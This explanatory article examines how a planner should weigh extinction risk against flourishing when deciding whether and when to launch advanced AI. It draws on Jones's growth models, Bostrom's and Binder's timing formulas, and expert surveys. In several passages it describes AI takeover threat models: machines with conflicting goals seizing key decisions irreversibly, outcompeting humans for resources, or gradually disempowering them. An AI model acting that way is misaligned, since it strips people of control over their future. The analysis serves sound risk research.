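# Safe development of a technology whose outcomes are extreme flourishing or extinction

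## What the problem is

A two-outcome technology is one that people expect to end either in extreme and lasting flourishing or in human extinction, with little chance of anything in between. Most of the literature is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes predictions about AI that range from "cornucopia", an economy productive enough to end scarcity, to human extinction after machines whose goals conflict with ours take over. A developer, meaning any company, state or project that could build such a technology, has to decide how fast to build it, how much testing to do first and whether to launch it at all.

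In the simplest version of the problem, launching the technology leads to extinction with probability p and flourishing with probability 1 − p. If flourishing is worth V and extinction is worth 0, launching has an expected value of (1 − p) × V. The decision-maker compares this with the value of continuing without the technology.

Research, testing and preparation may lower the probability p. This reduction is called safety progress. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is 20 percent today and that each year of work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A launch in five years would then carry a risk of about 12 percent, and a launch in ten years about 7 percent. So the choice is more often about when to launch than whether to launch, and waiting has its own disadvantages.

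Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to having a dangerous operation for advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient's risk of dying on any given day is small, but it accumulates, and a better surgeon may or may not become available in the meantime. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the common one with Russian roulette, where anyone who declines to play is safe. The surgery comparison fits individuals, who will all die eventually, better than it fits humanity as a whole, which might survive for a very long time without superintelligence.

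The lottery is a simplification. Bostrom treats launch as a single event because it makes the structure of the problem easier to see, but he concedes that there may instead be a long series of small advances and deployments. Some economists also doubt that either extreme is likely.

### How it differs from other dangerous technologies

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn, where each ball is a possible invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. Once a ball has been drawn, nobody can put it back. Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but thinks it would be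 unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

Bostrom's image can be extended to a two-outcome technology, which would be a ball that turns out either whiter than any before it or black. A grey ball is different because it brings some good and some harm together. Nobody can be sure of a two-outcome ball's colour before drawing it, but careful work beforehand improves the odds of a white one.

Nuclear weapons are Bostrom's example of a grey ball. At the peak of the Cold War the world had some 70,000 warheads, enough to devastate civilisation, yet no one has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945. Apart from an early worry that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere, the danger has been that somebody would fire the weapons, on purpose or by mistake. Deterrence, treaties and controls on plutonium and enriched uranium all work by making that less likely. These measures offer much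 less protection against a two-outcome technology, because launching it for its intended, peaceful purpose is dangerous even if everyone involved means well.

Other technologies do harm gradually, and people can repair much of it. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) points out that societies mostly permit new inventions and deal with problems as they appear. Governments responded to the hole in the ozone layer, for example, with the Montreal Protocol. Leaded petrol and asbestos were harder to deal with, but Nielsen reckons that for each such case there are thousands of innovations whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. This approach depends on early harms being small enough to survive and visible enough to learn from, so it fails if the first serious harm is extinction. It also takes time, and Nielsen doubts that institutions would have enough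 if AI improved very quickly.

Mirror bacteria are a different case because they have a catastrophic downside and no great upside. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" molecules and its proteins from "left-handed" ones; a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Nobody has made one, but *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026), which the research organisation RAND published in November, says scientists might do so in the next ten to 30 years.

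In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, 38 scientists warned that mirror bacteria would probably evade many of the immune defences of humans, animals and plants, as well as the viruses that normally kill bacteria (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They found few benefits to weigh against these risks. Mirror-image molecules might make long-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce the molecules without a living mirror cell. Some of the scientists had long hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most were sceptical about the danger at first. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence of safety emerges.

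In terms of the lottery, mirror bacteria have an uncertain but possibly large p and a small V, so refusing to develop them is easy, at least in principle. Refusing a two-outcome technology is harder because it means giving up an enormous benefit.

### Transition risk, state risk and the hazard rate

A technology's transition risk is the one-off chance that building or launching it causes extinction. In Bostrom's medical comparison, this is the patient's chance of dying during the operation. State risk is the danger that accumulates for as long as a situation lasts, like the patient's daily risk of a fatal heart attack.

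Natural threats to humanity are mostly state risks. The EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* explains that an asteroid of a given size is more likely to strike by 2030 than by 2029 because there is an extra year in which it could strike. State risks are therefore a reason to hurry towards whatever would remove them. Transition risks, which the entry also calls "step risks", give no general reason to hurry or to delay, because their size usually depends on how well people have prepared and on the details of the case, rather than on how long the transition takes.

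A single project can remove one danger and create another. Geoengineering, for example, might permanently end the dangers of climate change if it worked and cause a catastrophe if it went wrong. Its planners would have to weigh the risk of trying it against the risk of living longer with a warming climate.

Economists compare the two kinds of risk using the hazard rate, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it has not happened yet. A boiler with a one-in-100 chance of exploding in each year it is still intact has a hazard rate of 1 percent a year.

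Small yearly risks accumulate. If the risk of disaster is 1 percent a year, the chance of surviving two years is 0.99 × 0.99, and the chance of surviving 40 years is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. The chance of disaster within 40 years is therefore about 33 percent. Adding the 40 yearly risks would give 40 percent, which is too high because disaster can happen in year 30 only if it has not happened in the first 29. At the same yearly risk, the chance of disaster is just under 10 percent after ten years and passes 50 percent after 69.

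The economist Charles Jones uses this example in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). Jones imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use, a figure he admits is made up. The chance of surviving T years is e<sup>−δT</sup>, where δ is the hazard rate. With δ at 0.01 and T at 40, this again comes to about 0.67. In the simplest version of the model, all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, so choosing 40 years of use means taking a single gamble with a one-in-three chance of extinction. A hazard spread over many years and a one-off p can therefore describe the same gamble.

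In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) let the hazard rate change over time and conclude that catastrophe is eventually certain if the rate stays forever above some fixed positive level, however low. A civilisation has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if its hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough that the total over all future years is finite. Stopping all technological change would not achieve this if today's technology already carries some danger. In a later version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) make this their main criticism of earlier work, which often treated stagnation as perfectly safe.

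How much this matters for a decision today depends on the size of the hazard. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes give humanity a yearly extinction risk below one in 870,000. At that rate, waiting 40 years would add less than one chance in 20,000, and almost any measurable safety progress would justify the delay. The risk from nuclear war, engineered diseases and other human inventions is probably much larger, but there is no comparable record for estimating it. The answer also depends on who is deciding. Bostrom counts the 170,000 people who die every day as a harm of waiting, and for someone who is old or ill, the risk of dying during the wait is far larger than any risk to the species.

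This literature also uses a planner, an imagined single decision-maker who counts everyone's interests and has no rivals. Growiec and Prettner, for example, calculate how much extinction risk such a planner would accept in return for faster growth. The planner is a benchmark, not a proposal to put anyone in that position. If a company would launch at a risk of 10 percent and the planner would wait until the risk had fallen to 2 percent, the difference shows how far the company's incentives are from the common interest. The planner need not be patient. Trammell and Aschenbrenner vary how much their planner cares about future years, and their results change accordingly.

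### Why advanced AI is the main case

With most inventions, one can hope to keep the benefits and remove the danger, but Jones argues that with AI the two probably come together. An AI would be unlikely to have the power to threaten humanity if it added little to economic growth, but might well have it if it transformed living standards.

Growiec and Prettner define transformative AI as AI that lets machines do every economically valuable task better than people, without human help. Human labour would no longer limit production, so output could grow about as fast as computing hardware has historically, at 20 to 30 percent a year. That is about ten times as fast as the world economy has grown. But firms and governments that kept slow human decision-makers in charge would fall behind those that did not, so they expect machines to take over the key decisions too, irreversibly. Whether people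 flourished afterwards would depend on the goals the machines had when they took over.

Nielsen argues that benefit and danger are linked because both come from the same knowledge. Quantum mechanics helped to produce semiconductors and much of modern molecular biology, but also nuclear weapons. A superintelligence, meaning an AI that outperforms people at virtually any cognitive task, would speed up both beneficial and dangerous discoveries. Nielsen thinks the basic danger is this power, whoever holds it, more than the chance that an AI escapes human control. If Nielsen is right, the lottery is too simple a model of AI. Even if a launch went well, people could use the AI's discoveries years later to build a weapon that nobody can defend against. Part of the danger would then be a state risk that begins with the launch.

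By December 2026 the strongest AI models could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they were doing a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Transformative AI had not arrived, and forecasts of its arrival that Growiec and Prettner collected in the spring ranged from 2027 to 2047. In November the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, wrote in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial and deliberate slowdown.

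### Three questions

The planner must decide whether developing the technology is worth the risk. The answer depends on the probability of extinction, p, how quickly safety progress lowers p, the state risk of waiting, and how good the good outcome would be.

A real developer may not judge the gamble as the planner would. A company or government that succeeds may gain wealth, prestige or power over its rivals, but if it fails, nearly all of the people who die will be outsiders, most of whom had no say in the decision.

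Developers who would each prefer to wait may still go ahead if they fear that another will not wait. Ladish, in *Absent coordination, future technology will cause human extinction*, calls avoiding black balls both an uncertainty problem and a coordination problem. A thought experiment of Bostrom's shows how coordination can fail even when people know how to resolve the uncertainty. Suppose the leaders of the wartime American atomic bomb project had known that there was a 1 percent chance that a nuclear explosion would end all life on Earth, and that ten more years of study would settle whether it could. They would presumably have wanted humanity to wait. But they would also have feared that Germany was building a bomb and that Hitler would not stop for a 1 percent risk, and Bostrom thinks they might have gone ahead.

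## Whether the outcomes are really only extreme

The lottery leaves out every future in which people survive the technology but never flourish. People who defend this omission begin their argument with how powerful the technology would be and how hard its effects would be to undo.

### The case for two outcomes

An AI that outperformed people at every kind of work would also outperform them at science, weapons design and building better AI. Whoever or whatever directed it could therefore shape almost everything. Growiec and Prettner expect this power to end up in one place, because software costs almost nothing to copy and can run on all the available hardware. Small differences between rival systems would also grow as each improved itself, so one system would probably come to dominate.

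They also expect the change to be permanent. Machines improve much faster than human thinking, so people who had lost control would fall further behind every year. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*).

If both points are right, the goals the AI has when it takes over determine the long-run outcome. An AI whose goals fit human flourishing would pursue it with increasing means, while one with other goals would outcompete people for energy and raw materials.

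Power and irreversibility make an outcome permanent without making it extreme. A ruler with permanent control might want a fairly good world or a rather bad one, and the world would then stay that way. Ruling out such intermediate outcomes takes a further argument.

### Surviving without flourishing

Bostrom has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations "would over time asymptote to the optimal track". The philosopher William MacAskill and Guive Assadi compare this idea to gravity, which either captures a passing object or lets it escape. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they use the name Dichotomy for the premise that the future will almost certainly be either close to worthless or extremely good, whatever anyone does. The futures they count as close to worthless include extinction, a totalitarian regime that lasts forever, and a takeover by an AI that conserves a few humans,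 as people conserve giant pandas.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt that surviving civilisations would converge on the best future. An immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or deliberately avoid learning it. Very rich societies might spend most of their wealth on moral aims, since people want only so much for themselves, but the aims could be mistaken. They might, for example, build endless temples to a favoured god. Different groups might also divide up space among themselves. If half of all resources went to the best uses and half to nearly worthless ones, the future would have about half the value it could have had.

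Another defence of Dichotomy is that value has an upper limit, and that most futures in which humanity survives would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people living in freedom and peace. They would not give it up for a 0.1 percent chance of something even better and a 99.9 percent chance of painless extinction. Yet they find it very implausible that badness has a similar limit, since a hell with ten times as many victims seems many times worse. Some futures could then be far worse than extinction, the worst outcome in that gamble.

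Forethought's *Better Futures*, an essay series by MacAskill, partly written with Fin Moorhouse, separates the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value from the expected value of the future if we survive. *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, a summary of the series, multiplies the two. To use invented numbers, suppose the chance of surviving is 90 percent and a surviving civilisation achieves, on average, 20 percent of the best possible value. The product is 18 percent. Removing the remaining risk would raise it to 20 percent, while doubling the value of survival would raise it to 36 percent. MacAskill thinks more is at stake in improving the futures in which we survive, because a near-best future may be a narrow target that nobody reaches without trying hard to find out what is best.

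These distinctions can reverse a decision. In one of MacAskill and Assadi's examples, a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1 percent to zero, but its authoritarian rule would permanently lower the value of civilisation by 5 percent. If surviving without the world government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. A planner who looked only at the risk of catastrophe would accept the world government.

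One reader of *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the same argument, replied that most permanent arrangements that rule out the best futures would leave less than a tenth of the value, and so would count as existential catastrophes themselves. The reader accepted some exceptions, such as an even division of the universe between a good civilisation and a worthless one.

This reply holds only if the best futures are enormously better than nearly all the others. MacAskill and Assadi consider whether the best use of resources might produce over a thousand times as much value as most other likely uses, and they remain agnostic. Some people report moments of ecstasy for which they would give up years of life. But it is hard to prefer three days of the best possible experience, followed by almost ten years of neutral existence, to ten years as good as the best moments of an ordinary life. If the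 reader is right, there are still two clusters of outcomes, but the bad one may consist largely of futures in which people are alive and even comfortable, and preventing extinction would not improve those futures.

### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues object to the idea of a single decisive event. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over more of these roles, people lose the leverage this dependence gives them. People could permanently lose influence over what happens to them even if no AI seizes power or malfunctions, and each replacement may make sense by itself.

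Growiec and Prettner expect competition to push people throughout the economy to hand decisions to machines. This pressure is probably strongest in war, where waiting for human approval slows reactions. They note that AI was already searching for targets in Gaza in 2024, partly without human supervision.

One reply is that a slow process leaves time to notice and correct it. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the views of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI scientists, economists, skilled forecasters and others. Some respondents expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. But noticing the problem may not be enough if any firm or army that acts alone to correct it falls behind.

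Others accept the account but deny that it adds a third outcome, because they group permanent helplessness with extinction as a bad outcome. That grouping is right only if the helplessness is bad. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting on existential risk asked people in the field about this. One respondent to the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* thought extinction less than 10 percent likely but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. In a passage quoted in the discussion of the survey, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that an AI takeover would lead to literal extinction about a quarter of the time.

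An irreversible disaster is still possible under gradual disempowerment, but it would not follow from a single launch, so there may be no one moment at which a developer could decide to wait.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AI will bring either extreme soon. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and the internet, and regard it as a tool people can control. They distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy. They argue that the spread takes decades because organisations have to change how they work and because safety rules slow adoption where mistakes can do serious harm. They think this gives societies time to find and fix problems, as they have with earlier inventions.

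Many forecasts fall between extreme flourishing and extinction. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the median economist, AI company employee and skilled forecaster all expect the American economy to grow by 2.5 percent a year, compared with the 2 percent typical of medium-run official and private forecasts. Members of the expert panel also considered a scenario of rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that, in this scenario, the median expert expects American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, growth in advanced economies to reach 5 percent in 2050, and average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat. These gains in health and wealth would fall far short of ending scarcity.

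Growiec and Prettner's argument about competition is one reply, because firms that fear falling behind may adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity. AI companies can also use their own systems for research without waiting for the rest of the economy. Capabilities have advanced quickly. In a survey opened in April 2026, the median expert expected AI to complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours with 80 percent reliability by the end of the year. A model had reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor can accept that capabilities are advancing this quickly, since their argument is mainly about adoption.

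A stronger reply is that AI could still carry a serious risk of disaster even if it will most likely turn out to be normal. Someone who is 80 percent confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's view still has to decide what to do about the 20 percent chance that it is wrong. Precautions would be an easy choice if they did little harm in the normal case, but Narayanan and Kapoor think some would do real harm. Restricting who may build AI, for example, would concentrate power and could leave societies less resilient.

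### Adding a mediocre outcome

An example with invented numbers shows how much outcomes between the extremes can matter. Flourishing is worth 100, extinction 0 and life without the technology 60. As in the earlier example, the risk of extinction is 20 percent today and about 7 percent after ten years of safety progress. But waiting would lose 15 percent of the value, because people would die in the meantime and other disasters might happen.

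If everyone who survives flourishes, launching today is worth 0.8 × 100 = 80. Launching in ten years is worth 0.93 × 0.85 × 100, or about 79. The two are almost equal, and both are much better than never launching.

Suppose that survival leads to flourishing only half the time, and otherwise to a permanent, mediocre future worth 30. Survival is then worth 65 on average, and launching today is worth 0.8 × 65 = 52, less than the 60 for never launching. The break-even risk, the chance of extinction at which launching today and never launching are equally good, falls from 40 percent to about 8 percent.

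| Assumption | Launch today | Launch in ten years | Never launch |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Survival always brings flourishing | 80 | 79 | 60 |
| Survival brings flourishing half the time | 52 | 51 | 60 |
| Waiting raises the chance of flourishing from 50 to 70 percent | 52 | 62 | 60 |
| Waiting lowers it from 50 to 30 percent | 52 | 40 | 60 |

If the mediocre outcome is equally likely whether the launch is today or in ten years, it barely affects the choice between the two dates, because it reduces the value of both in the same proportion. The timing matters much more if waiting changes the chance of flourishing. The later launch would be the best option if ten years of preparation improved institutions as well as safety, but the worst if a less scrupulous developer took the lead during the delay.

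The value of the mediocre future matters too. If it were worth more than 50, launching today would again be better than never launching.

### What experts expect

The fullest breakdown of expert opinion comes from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. It asked AI researchers to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 percent probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity. The question received 2,704 answers.

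| Long-run effect | Median | Mean |
|---|---:|---:|
| Extremely good (for example, people soon flourish far more) | 10% | 23% |
| Good overall | 25% | 29% |
| Roughly neutral | 20% | 21% |
| Bad overall | 15% | 18% |
| Extremely bad (for example, extinction) | 5% | 9% |

On average, the researchers gave a 68 percent probability to the three middle outcomes and 32 percent to the two extremes. This is evidence against the strict premise that the outcomes are only extreme, though the categories are vague. One person might call a future good overall while another calls it a common-sense utopia, and MacAskill might place it far below the best possible future.

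*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64 percent of the researchers surveyed gave some probability to both extremes. Even among those who thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, 48 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more.

Only 15 percent of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted took part. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined because many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If the wording led respondents to rate extinction as more likely, they would probably give even more weight to outcomes between the extremes in a more neutral survey.

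The survey is also three years old, and newer ones cover narrower questions. In spring 2026 the expert panel estimated how large AI's impact would be by 2040, whether good or bad. On average the experts gave a 35 percent chance that it would be comparable to the impact of electricity, 24 percent to that of agriculture and 11 percent to that of the rise of humans. A few weeks later they estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause a catastrophe that killed more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 10 percent if AI progressed rapidly and 2 percent if slowly.

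People who work on existential risk are more worried. The median estimate among the 59 respondents to the February survey was a 25 percent chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, and answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent. Many of them presumably chose this work because they already thought the danger was large. Grace and colleagues cite much lower estimates from a 2022 study, in which forecasters with strong track records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 percent and AI experts put it at 3 percent.

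AI researchers may have become more cautious since 2023, when about 35 percent said slower progress would make them most optimistic. In November 2026, Sandle's *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* reported a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys asked different questions, and neither result is a forecast of outcomes.

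### Which arguments need the strict premise

Accepting a large risk of extinction for an enormous prize makes sense only if survival almost always brings that prize. In the worked example, a 50 percent chance of mediocrity was enough to make a 20 percent risk of extinction unacceptable. Models of when to launch, such as Bostrom's, require only that the average value of survival not depend on the launch date, because they can then use that average in place of V.

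Most of the other arguments require only that failure could be a shared, irreversible disaster. If failure could mean extinction or a permanent loss of control, the safety work has to succeed beforehand, however great or ordinary the technology's benefits would be. A developer that ignores the harm to outsiders will also take too much risk, whether success would bring utopia or slightly faster growth.

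Assuming that the only possible outcomes are flourishing and extinction can make competition look less serious than it is. If every successful launch led to flourishing for everyone, developers would have little reason beyond private gain to care who launched first. But if humanity could also survive under a permanent dictatorship, even a well-meaning developer has a reason to stay ahead of rivals it distrusts.

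## When a planner with no rivals should go ahead

A planner with no rivals can compare launching with holding back without worrying that someone else will launch first. The break-even risk depends on whether holding back means never launching or launching later. In the earlier worked example, launching today was better than never launching if the risk was below 40 percent. But the same planner might reject a risk of 20 percent if a few more years of work would halve it.

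### Growth against survival

Jones's simplest model has no safety progress. The planner chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g, and each year of use carries a hazard rate δ. If humanity survives this single gamble, everyone consumes c = c₀e<sup>gT</sup> for ever, where c₀ is consumption today. The planner therefore maximises

e<sup>−δT</sup> × u(c₀e<sup>gT</sup>),

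where u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, that a person gets from a year of life at consumption c. Being dead has a utility of zero.

An extra year of use has two effects. It lowers the chance of survival by a proportion δ, which costs δ × u(c). It also raises consumption by a proportion g, which adds g × c × u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more unit of consumption. The planner should continue as long as the loss is no larger than the gain. Dividing both by c × u′(c) gives the rule

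δ × v(c) ≤ g, where v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c)).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today. Estimates of what Americans will pay to avoid small risks of death imply that the life of a 40-year-old with 40 years left is worth about $10 million, or $250,000 a year. That is about six times average annual consumption, which is about $40,000.

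A 1 percent chance of extinction is then as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption forever. If a year of AI use raises consumption by 10 percent, that risk is worth taking. A 2 percent chance is as bad as losing 12 percent of consumption, so the planner should never switch the AI on. The break-even risk is 10/6, or about 1.7 percent a year.

At a hazard of 1 percent, the planner starts using the AI but eventually stops. As people get richer, they have more to lose and each extra dollar adds less to their lives, so v(c) rises. The planner should stop when v(c) reaches g/δ, which is 10 here.

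How soon that happens depends on relative risk aversion, γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ is 1, utility is logarithmic, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln(c/c₀), which reaches 10 when consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. When γ is 2, with today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57 percent higher than today.

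| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use at 1% hazard | Consumption afterwards | Total extinction risk | Years of use at 2% hazard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% | 0 |

The first two rows differ because only one assumes that utility has an upper limit. With γ at 2, a person's utility today is 6 and can never exceed 7, however rich they become. If the only alternative were today's living standard forever, a planner would accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction, even for infinite wealth. In a second model, Jones assumes the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI. The acceptable risk then falls to about 7 percent, because ordinary growth would bring people close to the limit anyway. Log utility has no limit, so a planner using it would accept any risk short of certain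 extinction in return for infinite wealth. Jones finds this unappealing and puts more trust in the results for higher values of γ.

The limit is open to doubt. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a forum post that extends the model, reports Trammell's objection that even an infinitely rich person a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. If new products keep raising the best life that money can buy, a very inventive AI could be worth more than the model allows.

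Houlden also changes the simple model's assumption that growth stops when the AI is off, which favours using the AI. Adding ordinary growth of 2 percent a year, and letting the danger arrive year by year, cuts the best period of use at a 1 percent hazard from 37 years to 15 when utility is almost logarithmic. When γ is 2 or 3, the planner never uses the AI. Ordinary growth supplies part of what the AI would have brought, and it makes the future that extinction would destroy more valuable. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2 percent, a 1 percent chance of extinction is as bad as permanently losing 13 percent of consumption, while a year of AI use adds only 8 percent more than ordinary growth.

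### The exception for longer lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. In Jones's second model, the planner faces a one-off risk and either adopts the AI permanently or never does. Without AI, 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the break-even risk if AI leaves mortality unchanged and if AI halves it.

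| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the mortality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

For a risk-averse planner, halving mortality matters far more than going from fast growth to infinite wealth, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra wealth does. If the planner ignored consumption and did not discount the future, doubling everyone's lifespan would justify a 50 percent risk of extinction, since a 50 percent chance of living 200 years is as good as 100 years for certain. Discounting makes the later years count for less, which lowers the acceptable risk to between a quarter and a third.

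Patience therefore has opposite effects in the two cases. For a planner with γ = 2 who is offered infinite consumption, much lower discounting reduces the break-even risk from 7 to 3 percent, because more of the future is at stake. If mortality also halves, the same change in discounting raises the break-even risk from 30 to 91 percent, because a patient planner gives more weight to the extra years that later generations would live.

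### Waiting for safety progress

Jones acknowledges that it may be better to delay until the risk has fallen, but these models do not allow for delay. The simplest model of delay, which Bostrom credits to Damon Binder (2021), compares the state risk of waiting with the transition risk of launching. The planner ignores consumption and seeks only to maximise the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch.

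Let m be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes and p(t) the transition risk if the launch takes place in year t. Humanity has to survive until the launch, which has a probability of e<sup>−mt</sup>, and then survive the launch itself. The planner maximises the product,

e<sup>−mt</sup> × (1 − p(t)).

Waiting lowers the first factor at the proportional rate m and raises the second at the proportional rate −p′(t)/(1 − p(t)), where −p′(t) is how fast the transition risk is falling. The planner should wait while safety improves faster than the background danger accumulates, and launch when the two rates are equal.

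Suppose safety progress removes the remaining transition risk at a steady yearly rate s, so that −p′ = s × p. The launch condition becomes s × p/(1 − p) = m, and solving for p gives the highest risk at which the planner should launch:

p* = m/(m + s).

With a background hazard of 0.1 percent a year and safety progress of 10 percent a year, p* is 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. If the transition risk is 20 percent today, it will take 30 years to fall to that level. Humanity would run a 3 percent risk of extinction from another cause in the meantime, but its overall chance of success would rise from 80 to about 96 percent.

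The answer depends heavily on m, the annual background hazard, which nobody knows well. If m were 1 percent, the acceptable transition risk would rise to 9 percent. If natural causes were the only other danger, at the rate of one in 870,000 a year that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite, the planner should wait almost a century, until the transition risk had fallen to about one in 87,000.

The value of flourishing does not appear in the formula because it affects every launch date equally. Without safety progress, s is zero and p* is 100 percent, so the planner should launch at any risk short of certain extinction. This is because a background hazard that never falls eventually makes extinction certain. If treaties or better vaccines could lower the hazard without the technology, never launching might be safer.

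The formula also works only if safety progress is steady. Suppose the transition risk is 20 percent and will stay there for three years, until a new method cuts it to 5 percent. A planner who compares only this year with the next would launch at once, because waiting one year would not lower the risk. But waiting three years would raise the chance of success from 80 to nearly 95 percent.

Houlden made a mistake of this kind when adding pauses to Jones's model. During a pause, the AI's yearly hazard falls from 1 percent by 10 or 20 percent a year, while the economy grows by the usual 2 percent. In one case the best choice was a five-year pause, which cut the hazard to 0.6 percent, and in another it was a 13-year pause, which cut it to 0.27 percent. In most cases, the original table showed no pause. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had found local optima, which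 were better than similar choices but not the best overall. New code found that a pause is best in some of these cases, so the original table understates the case for waiting.

### Counting deaths during the wait

In Binder's model only extinction counts as a loss, so deaths from old age before the launch don't count. Bostrom counts the remaining years of everyone now alive. The average person has about 40 years left, which corresponds to a yearly risk of death of 2.5 percent. After a successful launch, medicine would keep everyone's risk at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years.

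If the only alternative is never to launch, launching gives an expected (1 − p) × 1,400 years of life instead of 40, where p is the risk of extinction. Launching is the better choice as long as p is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent. This threshold depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years. If AI added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if life after the launch were also twice as good.

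A planner who can wait should be much more careful. In Bostrom's timing model, the best moment to launch is when p has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ and m₁ are yearly mortality before and after a successful launch and r is the rate of safety progress. This is almost Binder's formula with 2.5 percent in place of 0.1 percent. The small difference in the numerator is there because some people would still die after the launch. With safety progress of 10 percent a year, the planner should launch at a risk of about 19 percent.

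| Yearly safety progress | Highest risk at which to launch | Wait from 20% risk | Wait from 50% risk | Wait from 80% risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 97% | None | None | None |
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk is 50 percent and falls by 1 percent of its current level each year, a year of waiting removes half a percentage point of risk while 2.5 percent of people die. If the risk falls by 90 percent a year, almost all of it is gone within two years, so there is little reason to wait longer. The longest waits occur in between, where each year reduces the risk by a worthwhile amount but the work takes a long time. An early launch is safe only when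 progress is fast; when progress is slow, the planner launches despite the risk because waiting would not help much.

Bostrom then makes the planner more realistic. With an initial risk of 50 percent and safety progress of 10 percent a year, a discount rate of 3 percent lengthens the best wait from 9.4 to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the wait shortens to 6.7 years. If extra years of life also gradually lose value, the wait lengthens to 8.4 years, and the risk at launch is about 21 percent.

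Even an enormous benefit would not justify launching today if the risk were too high, because a later launch could achieve it too. With the same discounting and safety progress, an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk of extinction were below about 34 percent.

### Pausing once the system exists

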